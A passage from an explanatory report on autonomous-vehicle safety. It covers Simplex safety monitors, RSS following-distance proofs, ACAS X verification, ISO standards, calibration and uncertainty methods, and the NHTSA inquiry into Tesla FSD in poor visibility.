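Rules about what is in front of the car are harder to write. Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn’t Magic and Shouldn’t Be Treated as Such*, wants software to keep tracking people who pass out of view. His example is the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco after another car had struck her and thrown her into its path. The robotaxi had been tracking her, but did not recognise her when she reappeared. An engineer writing such a rule has to decide how long the car should keep tracking a hidden person and how far that person might have moved.

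### A complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known design for this purpose is Simplex. Engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can prove safe
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do little more than brake
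- a monitor, which decides which of the two controls the machine

At each check, the monitor calculates whether the safe controller could still prevent a collision if the complex controller stayed in charge until the next check. If not, the monitor switches to the safe controller.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 45 mph, and its safe controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 29 metres to stop, ignoring the time the braking force takes to build up. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the safe controller before the gap falls below 31 metres.

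The proof of safety is that the car starts in a state from which the safe controller can stop it in time, and at each step the monitor keeps it in such a state. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so developers can retrain that controller without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It therefore doesn't have to drive as well as the complex controller.

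A Simplex design also gives the monitor's commands priority, whereas the brakes on Uber's test car had no way to rank competing commands.

### Finding obstacles without naming them

The monitor still has to detect the obstacle, but *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that it can do so with far less information than the main system needs. To avoid a collision, the monitor needs the distance to the obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not need to classify the obstacle as a pedestrian or a bicycle, a task Uber's software got wrong.

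*Perception Simplex* (2022) builds a monitor on this idea, using a conventional geometric method to find obstacles in lidar data. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition under which the method is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

Here *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose, with invented values, that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The monitor is then certain to find anything at least 0.6 metres tall at 40 metres, but something 0.3 metres tall, such as a person lying in the road, only within 10 metres. To be sure of stopping for that person, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared would have to stay below about 26 mph, even if it reacted instantly.

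A monitor that overrides a learned driving system can also cause a lot of needless braking. Bansal and colleagues made a learned system miss an obstacle in a simulator. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone hit it in all ten runs, while the car with a monitor always stopped in time. When they moved the obstacle to the next lane, where the car could pass it safely, the learned system alone finished every run. The car with the monitor finished only one run in ten, because the monitor stopped it for an obstacle that was not in its way.

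They raised this to seven runs in ten by giving the monitor the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The monitor could then respond to an obstacle in the next lane by easing off the throttle. Engineers normally keep learned outputs out of a monitor, but Bansal and colleagues argue that this one is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. This independence is weak because, in their test, a single network produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so low sun could cause errors in both at once. Their analysis shows that when both fail, the car may be at greater risk than with a monitor that uses no learned outputs.

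The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that the obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car. It does not hold if a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car.

### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for cars in moving traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives formulas for five principles that most drivers would accept. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way. A driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

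For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_rear × ρ + ½ × a_rear × ρ² + (v_rear + a_rear × ρ)² / (2 × b_rear) − v_front² / (2 × b_front)

or zero, if the result is negative. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_rear | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| v_front | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
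| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a_rear | The most the rear car may accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_rear | The least the rear car will brake after that | 6 m/s² |
| b_front | The most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the 10.25 metres the rear car covers before it responds. By then it could be travelling at 21 metres per second, so it needs another 36.75 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25, or 22 metres, which the rear car covers in 1.1 seconds at its initial speed.

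While the gap is larger than the formula's minimum, the rules don't restrict how the rear car drives. When the gap becomes too small, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 6 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. The formula leaves just enough room for this, so the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes formal proofs of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

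A car applies the rules to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require it to speed up for one road user while braking for another. RSS also fits into Simplex. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version in which the monitor switches control to the required braking response when the gap is too small, and switches back once the gap is safe by a clear margin.

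### What the RSS proof assumes

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse, and the rear car responds and brakes as well as assumed. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres. The rear car then has 5 metres less than it needs to stop, and hits the front car at about 17 mph.

A more cautious assumption would prevent that crash but increase the gap. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the minimum gap would be 47 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. Like the cost ratio in the braking rule, these values are a judgement about how much risk to accept in exchange for being able to drive, and the researchers think regulators should help set them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes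 that nobody can ensure future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles will behave.

Road conditions matter as much as other drivers. If a wet patch under the rear car cuts its braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, the minimum gap rises from 22 to about 40 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that such variation makes it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much. The paper considers giving the car different values for different conditions, but the car might then misjudge which conditions it is in, so choosing the right numbers for a fixed rule still involves an estimate.

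If every assumption holds, the proof guarantees that a car following RSS will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules. Other road users who break the rules can still hit the car. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it.

This distinction matters most for pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to keep its normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, it is not responsible under RSS. A planner that weighed probabilities and consequences might have slowed the car before she moved.

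The calculation also needs correct positions and speeds. In Tempe, RSS would have required the car to brake for Herzberg in time, but a monitor that took her speed from Uber's software could have missed the danger too.

### A monitor that watches the car's path

Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, designed a monitor with its own perception for an experimental vehicle in Munich. It has a separate lidar mounted low at the front and a small computer, and it can apply the brakes. It takes only the planned path from the main driving system.

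The monitor uses that path to work out the corridor that the car's body will sweep, as far ahead as the car needs to react and stop. It ignores lidar points outside this corridor and groups the rest into objects. It brakes if an object is within stopping distance in two successive scans, or in a single scan if the object is very close and blocks enough of the way. It also brakes if an object will still be in the corridor when the car arrives and the car has almost no time left to brake. It can also combine weaker evidence from position and timing.

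The shape of the corridor makes a large difference on bends. In simulations with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path, a simpler parallelogram-shaped zone detected it too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of trials, compared with none for the curved corridor.

Pan and colleagues then tested the braking rule in 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking car ahead and 200,000 with a small target crossing the path, at speeds of 3 to 30 km/h.

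| | Braking car ahead | Crossing target |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that prompt braking could have avoided | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Monitor braked | 140,217 | 26,276 |
| Monitor did not brake | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Trials that needed no braking | 18 | 71,497 |
| False alarms | 4 | 799 (1.12%) |

Crossings are harder mainly because the monitor has so little time. In the trials with a car ahead, it was already tracking that car at the start. But it ignores everything outside the corridor, so it detects a crossing pedestrian only once she is in the car's way. It scans ten times a second, and a single scan gives her position but not her speed. In the trials, it had no stable track of the target until after three scans, by which time a car at 30 km/h has travelled about 2.5 metres.

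Once the monitor has a stable track, it stops relying on position alone and requires several urgent scans in a row before braking. A narrow target that may soon walk out of the way does not count as urgent until the gap is small. Requiring fewer scans would catch more crossings but cause more false alarms. Even at the present false-alarm rate, a car with 100 encounters a day like the ones that needed no braking would make about one needless emergency stop a day.

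The figure of 26,276 also counts braking commands, not crashes avoided. For crossing targets, the monitor braked on average 0.35 seconds before the collision would have happened, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start working. In another 93,840 crossings, the car could not have avoided a collision even by braking at the first scan that showed the target in the corridor. Watching the pavement as well would give the monitor more time, but it would then have to predict who is about to step out.

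Pan and colleagues expect the main system to handle any crossing it can detect early. How often the whole car would miss a pedestrian therefore depends on how often the main system and the monitor miss the same person, so 24.2% is not the whole car's miss rate.

### Checking the ACAS X table against proven limits

Engineers can also apply fixed rules to a statistical system's decisions before the system goes into use. ACAS X, which gives pilots the advice with the lowest expected cost, is well suited to this because its decisions come mostly from a table that engineers can inspect.

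In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision. They proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and then compared them with the table's advice at about 649 billion points.

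Assuming pilots took three seconds to respond, 97.7% of the points passed, but this is not a safety rate because it includes points where no advisory was provably safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice was not provably safe even though a better advisory was available.

In one of these cases, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and would have passed safely through the other aircraft's altitude. The table advised the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off and nearly collided with the other about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the error largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the ACAS X team began to improve. Simulating millions of typical encounters could easily have missed such a case.

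The 15 billion points would not all lead to crashes, because the proofs treat each advisory as final, whereas ACAS X would often have corrected its advice later. The proofs also assume perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer dropped the straight-line assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) and proved that a pilot has a safe response even if the other aircraft turns or changes its climb rate. Their proof still has to assume a limit on how sharply that aircraft can manoeuvre, much as RSS has to assume a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake.

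Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the safe regions in flight. A monitor could check each advisory and replace any that fell outside its safe region, or the designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when they compute the table. The second option would build the fixed rule into the calculation that weighs outcomes by their probability, so a designer can use both.

### When the monitor shares the system's blind spots

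Unlike ACAS X, a car's monitor has no transponder signals to rely on. Chambers (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, compares a car with a chemical reactor or nuclear power plant. The plant's monitor can measure the plant's true state with simple, reliable instruments, so it can shut the plant down however badly the main controller behaves. Chambers argues that a car needs an opaque AI system to interpret the video or the lidar map. The monitor may therefore depend on the same kind of perception it is supposed to check.

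This view is too pessimistic about obstacles already in the way. Lidar measures distance directly, so ordinary geometry can establish that something solid is 20 metres ahead. A monitor working from the raw distances would probably have braked for the bus the Cruise car hit.

The objection is much stronger for anything that depends on meaning or intention. A distance measurement cannot show whether a child at the kerb will step out, or whether the object ahead is an empty box the car could safely hit. The monitor needs either a prediction, which brings back the original problem, or a fixed assumption. Assuming that every child will step out would make the car crawl past every school, while the assumption that children stay on the pavement will sometimes be wrong.

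Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor its own sensors, having it use raw distances, and writing its software differently. *Perception Simplex* points out that running several copies of the same program does not help with a flaw in the algorithm, because every copy has it. Different software does not help if both programs use the same dirty lidar, and a second lidar does not help much in thick fog. No combination of cameras, radar and lidar on the car can reliably detect a child behind a parked van.

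Even a small share of failures with a common cause can undo most of the benefit of having two sensing systems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and rely on independent sensing systems to achieve it. If two systems fail independently, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours and both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, they will fail together about once in 3.2 million hours. That is more than 300 times as often as the target allows, and testing each system separately would not reveal it.

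### What the ISO standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of this problem. Each affects how a developer would justify a Simplex design, though none requires one.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a chip that fails or a program that violates its specification. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The rating determines how rigorous their work must be. Developers may divide a safety requirement between two parts of a system, so a simple monitor can meet the strictest requirements while the learned system meets less strict ones. They must then show that the two parts are sufficiently independent, which means looking for single faults that could disable both.

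Bansal and colleagues read the standard as barring unverifiable learned outputs from the safety layer, and they tried to relax that rule for lane boundaries. Chambers quotes Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist, on a similar difficulty with IEC 61508, a standard for industrial systems. Ladkin says none of the people he knows working on its new edition can see how a deep neural network could meet its software requirements. Many of them are instead drafting a document on how to enclose such networks within critical systems.

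A car can satisfy ISO 26262 and still drive badly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. Much of what went wrong in Tempe was of this kind. The standard requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk in known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones. These requirements apply to the monitor as well as the learned system. For the Munich monitor, such errors would include late detection of crossing pedestrians and emergency stops for people who were about to walk clear.

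ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles. Developers must set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit the conditions in which it will operate, analyse its errors and keep checking it after release. They must then use this evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A monitor can support that argument by limiting the harm from the component's errors, but developers need evidence that it catches the errors the component actually makes.

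## Whether a system's confidence falls when it is wrong

Developers could catch a system's errors much more easily if its confidence always fell when it made one. A self-driving car could then slow down or hand over control whenever its confidence dropped below a set level.

All three views depend on how reliably a system's confidence falls when it is wrong. A planner that weighs how likely and how bad each outcome is will not brake for a person in the road if the software puts the chance of a person there at 0.01%. A safety monitor that takes over when the main system is unsure will never do so when that system is confident but wrong. If confidence did fall reliably, Cummings's case for a ban would also be weaker, because it rests on the claim that nobody can tell when these systems will fail.

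### Measuring and correcting calibration

To check whether a model is well calibrated, engineers run it on labelled examples kept out of its training. They group the predictions by score, then compare the average score in each group with the share that were right. A reliability diagram plots the share that were right against the average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

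Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average score of 95% and gets 90% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average score of 70% and gets 60% right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points.

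Guo and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that a small network of a 1990s design was close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate but badly overconfident. They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score *z* for each class, and a function called softmax turns these into numbers that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same constant, *T*:

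*p*_k = exp(*z*_k / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*_j / *T*)

Engineers choose the *T* that best fits the held-out examples. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence is 98% when *T* is 1 and 88% when *T* is 2. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the large network's ECE from about 16.5% to 1.3%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the model makes the same errors, but its confidence better matches how often it is right.

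These methods suit photo classifiers better than self-driving cars. A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box and no score, so a calibration check that covers only its detections leaves out the most dangerous errors.

The usual measure is also too coarse for deciding when to brake. Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 groups of equal width, and the lowest covers probabilities from 0 to 6.7%. If the car should brake hard when the risk exceeds 0.1%, that group includes both cases where it should brake and cases where it should carry on. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 situations that each carry a true 0.1% risk, engineers would expect one real hazard, and more than a third of the time they would find none.

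### Errors that gather in the glare

Suppose a detector gives each of 100,000 frames a score of 99% and is right in 99% of them. Its ECE is zero, even if all 1,000 errors fall in 2,000 frames of sun glare. In that case, the detector is right in only half of the glare frames, so its score there is 49 points too high. It is right in all of the other 98,000, so its score there is one point too low. These differences cancel when averaged over all the frames.

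Temperature scaling would change nothing here, because the scores already match the overall accuracy. A rule that slowed the car whenever confidence fell below 95% would never take effect. Engineers could expose the fault by drawing a separate reliability diagram for frames with glare, but only if someone had thought of glare and labelled those frames. The car would also have to detect glare to correct the scores on the road.

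### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of answers, or a region of space, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers want to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. They take recordings of 999 pedestrians that they did not use in training and measure how far each pedestrian ended up from the model's prediction. They sort these errors and pick the 990th smallest, say 1.4 metres. The car then draws a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around each position it predicts.

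If a new pedestrian resembles the recorded ones, the model's error for her is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the circle contains her. The proof holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated, though a poor model produces a larger circle.

The guarantee holds only if the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. If engineers recorded pedestrians in dry daylight and the car is driving through rain at night, the guarantee no longer applies. The circle stays the same size, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is now too small.

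Even when the assumption holds, 99% is an average, like the 99% accuracy of the detector in the glare example. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and the truth could lie outside the region in 360 of them. Many of these errors would be harmless, for instance because the pedestrian has moved further from the car than predicted. But they could also happen consecutively, and 360 in a row would last 36 seconds.

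Engineers can raise the coverage, but to allow only one uncovered decision an hour they would need about 99.997% and at least 35,999 calibration cases. Successive frames of the same pedestrian would not count as separate cases. With the minimum number, the radius would equal the largest error among the calibration cases, and a car that kept clear of such large circles might hardly move in a busy street. Engineers can also calibrate separately for glare, rain and darkness, which restores the guarantee within each condition, provided the car can tell which one it is in.

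### Noise in the world and gaps in the model

McAllister and colleagues wanted cars to carry forward two kinds of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may not have decided whether to cross, and no amount of training data would settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. A model would have such a gap if its training data included nobody pushing a bicycle across a road.

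A single network's confidence score does not reliably show gaps in its training. The softmax function divides 100% among the classes the network was built with, so an unfamiliar object still gets one of those labels, sometimes with a high score.

An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can reveal some of the gaps. Suppose two networks each put the chance that a pedestrian will cross at 50%. Both rate the outcome as uncertain. If one network instead gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned different things about scenes like this one. Engineers distinguish the two cases using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. They subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The result is 0 bits when both networks predict 50% and about 0.92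 bits when they predict 99% and 1%.

Training several networks and running them in a moving car takes more computation than using one. Randomly switching off parts of a single network, the method McAllister and colleagues describe, takes less. A detector of unfamiliar input typically compares the network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It can miss an unfamiliar scene if the network never learned the features that make the scene different, and it can raise false alarms over an unusual but harmless billboard.

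Ovadia and colleagues compared several of these methods on blurred or otherwise corrupted test images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling tuned on clean images lost much of its benefit, and ensembles generally performed best. But an ensemble gives a warning only when its members disagree, and networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

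### Five detectors approach a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested an ensemble of five widely used object detectors on images from a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They recorded the average and spread of the five confidence scores at each distance. The ensemble passed if its average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the distance the car needed to stop comfortably on a dry road.

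The first set of tests covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects hiding the sign. In many of them, the average passed 0.75 early enough and kept rising. Among the weather conditions, fog and low light worsened the results most.

In one test on a rainy night, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average score was close to zero at the stopping distance. It climbed to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 12.55 metres. If the car had then taken roughly one second to react, as the stopping distance allows for, it would have passed the sign before it began to brake.

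The fall in confidence is surprising because the detectors had a closer view of the sign by then. It may simply be that one detector lost the sign, since losing a score of 0.65 lowers an average of five scores by 0.13. At 30 mph the car covers the distance between the peak and the recovery in about 0.3 seconds, so a tracker could probably have kept following the sign until confidence recovered.

The delay mattered more than the dip, and the ambulance caused most of it. In clear weather with the ambulance in the same place, the average didn't reach 0.75 until the car was less than 13.55 metres away. Darkness and rain delayed it by about one more metre. They would matter much more in practice, because the team kept the dry-road stopping distance in the rain. Their formula implies that a car on wet asphalt could need about 51 metres to stop.

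The threshold of 0.75 is also very high for a safety decision. If the scores were true probabilities, braking only at 0.75 or above would make sense only if a needless stop were three times as bad as running the sign. In another simulated test, with a tree in the way, heavy rain and fog, the average confidence was about 0.70 at the stopping distance, so a lower threshold would have counted the sign as detected. In the ambulance tests no threshold would have helped, because confidence at that distance was almost zero.

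The team also made two runs in a real car with a human driver and a person standing in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the detectors' average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was roughly 10 metres away, then recovered before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero from 39 metres to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the detectors barely disagreed.

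The worst result for an ensemble is for every detector to miss an object, because the output is then the same as for an empty road. Two features of the design made this more likely. All five detectors were trained on the same general collection of photographs, so they may have tended to miss the same objects. The team also set every score below 0.20 to zero, so detectors that gave the sign anything from 0 to 0.19 would have appeared to agree perfectly.

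Vassilev and colleagues tested only stop signs, using only camera images, mostly from a simulator with simplified weather. Commercial cars have detectors trained for driving, and many also use maps, radar or lidar. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often such cars miss a stop sign, but they show that five detectors can all miss the same one without any indication of uncertainty.

### When a robot should act and when it should defer

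A machine can use its confidence to decide whether to act. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied robots that act when their uncertainty is at or below a threshold and otherwise defer to a fallback, such as waiting. Lowering the threshold makes the robot defer more often. Their models had to recognise what a person was doing from video or wearable sensors.

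The first test was whether the model's uncertainty was higher for wrong answers. On EGO4D, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, the model was right 63.5% of the time. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This model's confidence tends to fall when it is wrong, but there are many exceptions.

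The model also has to be fairly accurate before its uncertainty is useful. Among weaker versions trained on less data, uncertainty became a stable guide to errors only above a certain accuracy, about 33%, 58% or 70% depending on the dataset. Above that level, the method of measuring uncertainty made little difference. On EGO4D, an ensemble of three networks and a simple softmax score led to the same decision in 99.5% of cases when both acted equally often.

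The choice of threshold mattered far more. To set it, Gaus and colleagues minimised the expected cost per decision:

*J*(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ))

Here τ is the threshold, Cov is the share of cases in which the robot acts, and Risk is the share of those actions that are wrong. C_err is the penalty for a wrong action, and C_def is the penalty for deferring. When the penalty for errors was low, the best threshold was 1.0, at which the robot always acts. When it was 20 times the penalty for deferring, the best threshold was 0.236. These thresholds are specific to the study's uncertainty scale, and the same values would mean something different on another robot.

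For a single case, the formula reduces to a rule much like the one for braking, which is to act only if the chance of being wrong is below C_def / C_err. That threshold is 5% when C_err is 20 times C_def. On EGO4D, acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, still far above 5%. If C_def is 1, the expected loss per case is 7.3 for always acting, about 1.3 for acting on that tenth, and 1 for never acting. Unless some smaller group of predictions has an error rate below 5%, this robot should not act on any of them.

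The formula also assumes that deferring carries a fixed penalty. When the researchers changed the fallback in a simple navigation simulation from waiting safely to moving straight ahead, collisions and the total penalty both rose substantially. A car at 45 mph keeps moving while it slows down or a human takes over, so the penalty for deferring depends on the car's speed and the traffic behind it.

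The most worrying result is that the model was often more confident about activities it had never been trained on than about familiar ones. Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the classes out of training, then tested the model on them. On EGO4D, its average confidence was 73.8% for the unseen activities and 66.3% for the familiar ones. A randomly chosen unseen example had higher uncertainty than a familiar one only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figures for the other two datasets were 42% and 49%. The researchers think the unseen activities looked enough like known ones for the model to assign them confidently to the nearest class.

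When the researchers held back the rarest classes instead, the EGO4D figure rose to 67%, so the result depends on which classes are new to the system. Damaged input was less of a problem, since uncertainty predicted errors about as well as before even with half the video frames missing. The study also reports that deferring cut the error rate on these damaged videos to 11.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% error rate for the most confident tenth of undamaged videos.

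Recognising household activities is very different from driving, and the researchers did not test a dedicated detector of unfamiliar input on the unseen classes. But the same thing could happen on a road. A person lying down looks more like a bag of rubbish than like most pedestrians in a training set, so a network could label her as debris with high confidence.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

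In Tempe, the software's changing labels were at least a sign of uncertainty that a better design could have used. US investigators are now examining crashes in which Tesla's software warned drivers too late or not at all.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies only on cameras to steer and brake while a human driver watches the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. It serves much the same purpose as a detector of unfamiliar input.

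On 18 March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD software to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In each of the crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com report, says that in the fatal crash a 2021 Model Y hit a pedestrian.

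That crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the visibility software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the problem with glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

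Nine crashes can't show how often the software fails. Investigators selected them because something had gone wrong, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the same software gave a driver a timely warning. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. The agency is analysing six more incidents.

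In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla what confidence value triggers each alert. It asked how many times two versions of the visibility software were right and wrong, with misses and false alarms counted separately. It also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, which conditions the software cannot recognise at all, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility had caused more misses.

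A good detector is of little use if the driver doesn't notice its alert. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked Tesla to explain why.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the individual crashes and the attempts to reduce false braking. The public may not learn much from the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

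The investigation was still open after mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it, and the regulator does not appear to have announced a finding since. Its July letter still refers to an "alleged defect". If the allegation is right, FSD and the software meant to detect camera failures relied on the same impaired images, so FSD missed the vehicles ahead and the software missed some of the failures.

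### A test of whether confidence falls in time

A developer could test whether a particular car's confidence falls when it is wrong, without waiting for more crashes. It would freeze the software and set the confidence threshold in advance. An independent laboratory would then test the car, on a track and on recorded drives, in situations designed to make its perception fail, such as glare, fog, dust and partly hidden people. The laboratory would keep some conditions and objects secret so that the developer could not train for them. Extra sensors beside the track, or people reviewing the recordings, would establish what was really there.

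The laboratory would then count the serious perception errors and find the share in which confidence fell below the threshold while the car could still stop. If the car needs 29 metres to stop, a drop in confidence at 25 metres would count as a failure. A missed pedestrian would also count as a failure if the car had no score for her and no other warning. The laboratory would count each encounter once, however many frames it lasted, because errors in successive frames often share a cause.

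If a system made a serious error in 300 independent encounters and its confidence fell in time in every one, the laboratory could be 95% sure that the failure rate in similar encounters was below 1%. It would need about 300 encounters for each condition, because otherwise good results in fog could hide bad ones in glare. A car could also pass by always reporting low confidence, so the test would need a limit on unnecessary slowing in ordinary traffic. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after any update that changed perception.

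If confidence fell in time even under the secret conditions, there would be a good case for letting the car act on its own estimates and defer when unsure. If confidence fell only under conditions the developer had prepared for, the developer should limit the car to those conditions with rules that don't use the confidence score, such as a ban on driving in fog, enforced using weather reports and roadside sensors. If confidence stayed high in everyday glare while the car failed to detect people, no confidence threshold could make the car safe to drive into a low sun.

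## Whether road data can show that fewer people will die

A crash record includes the harmful errors a system makes with full confidence. A regulator that can't predict when a driverless car will fail could therefore allow it on the road if its record showed that fewer people would die. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough data to test this. Its record is now good evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, but does not quite show the same for deaths.

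### Counting human and driverless crashes alike

Raw crash counts are a poor guide to safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. Its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but a change in the reporting rules probably explains part of that fall. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police.

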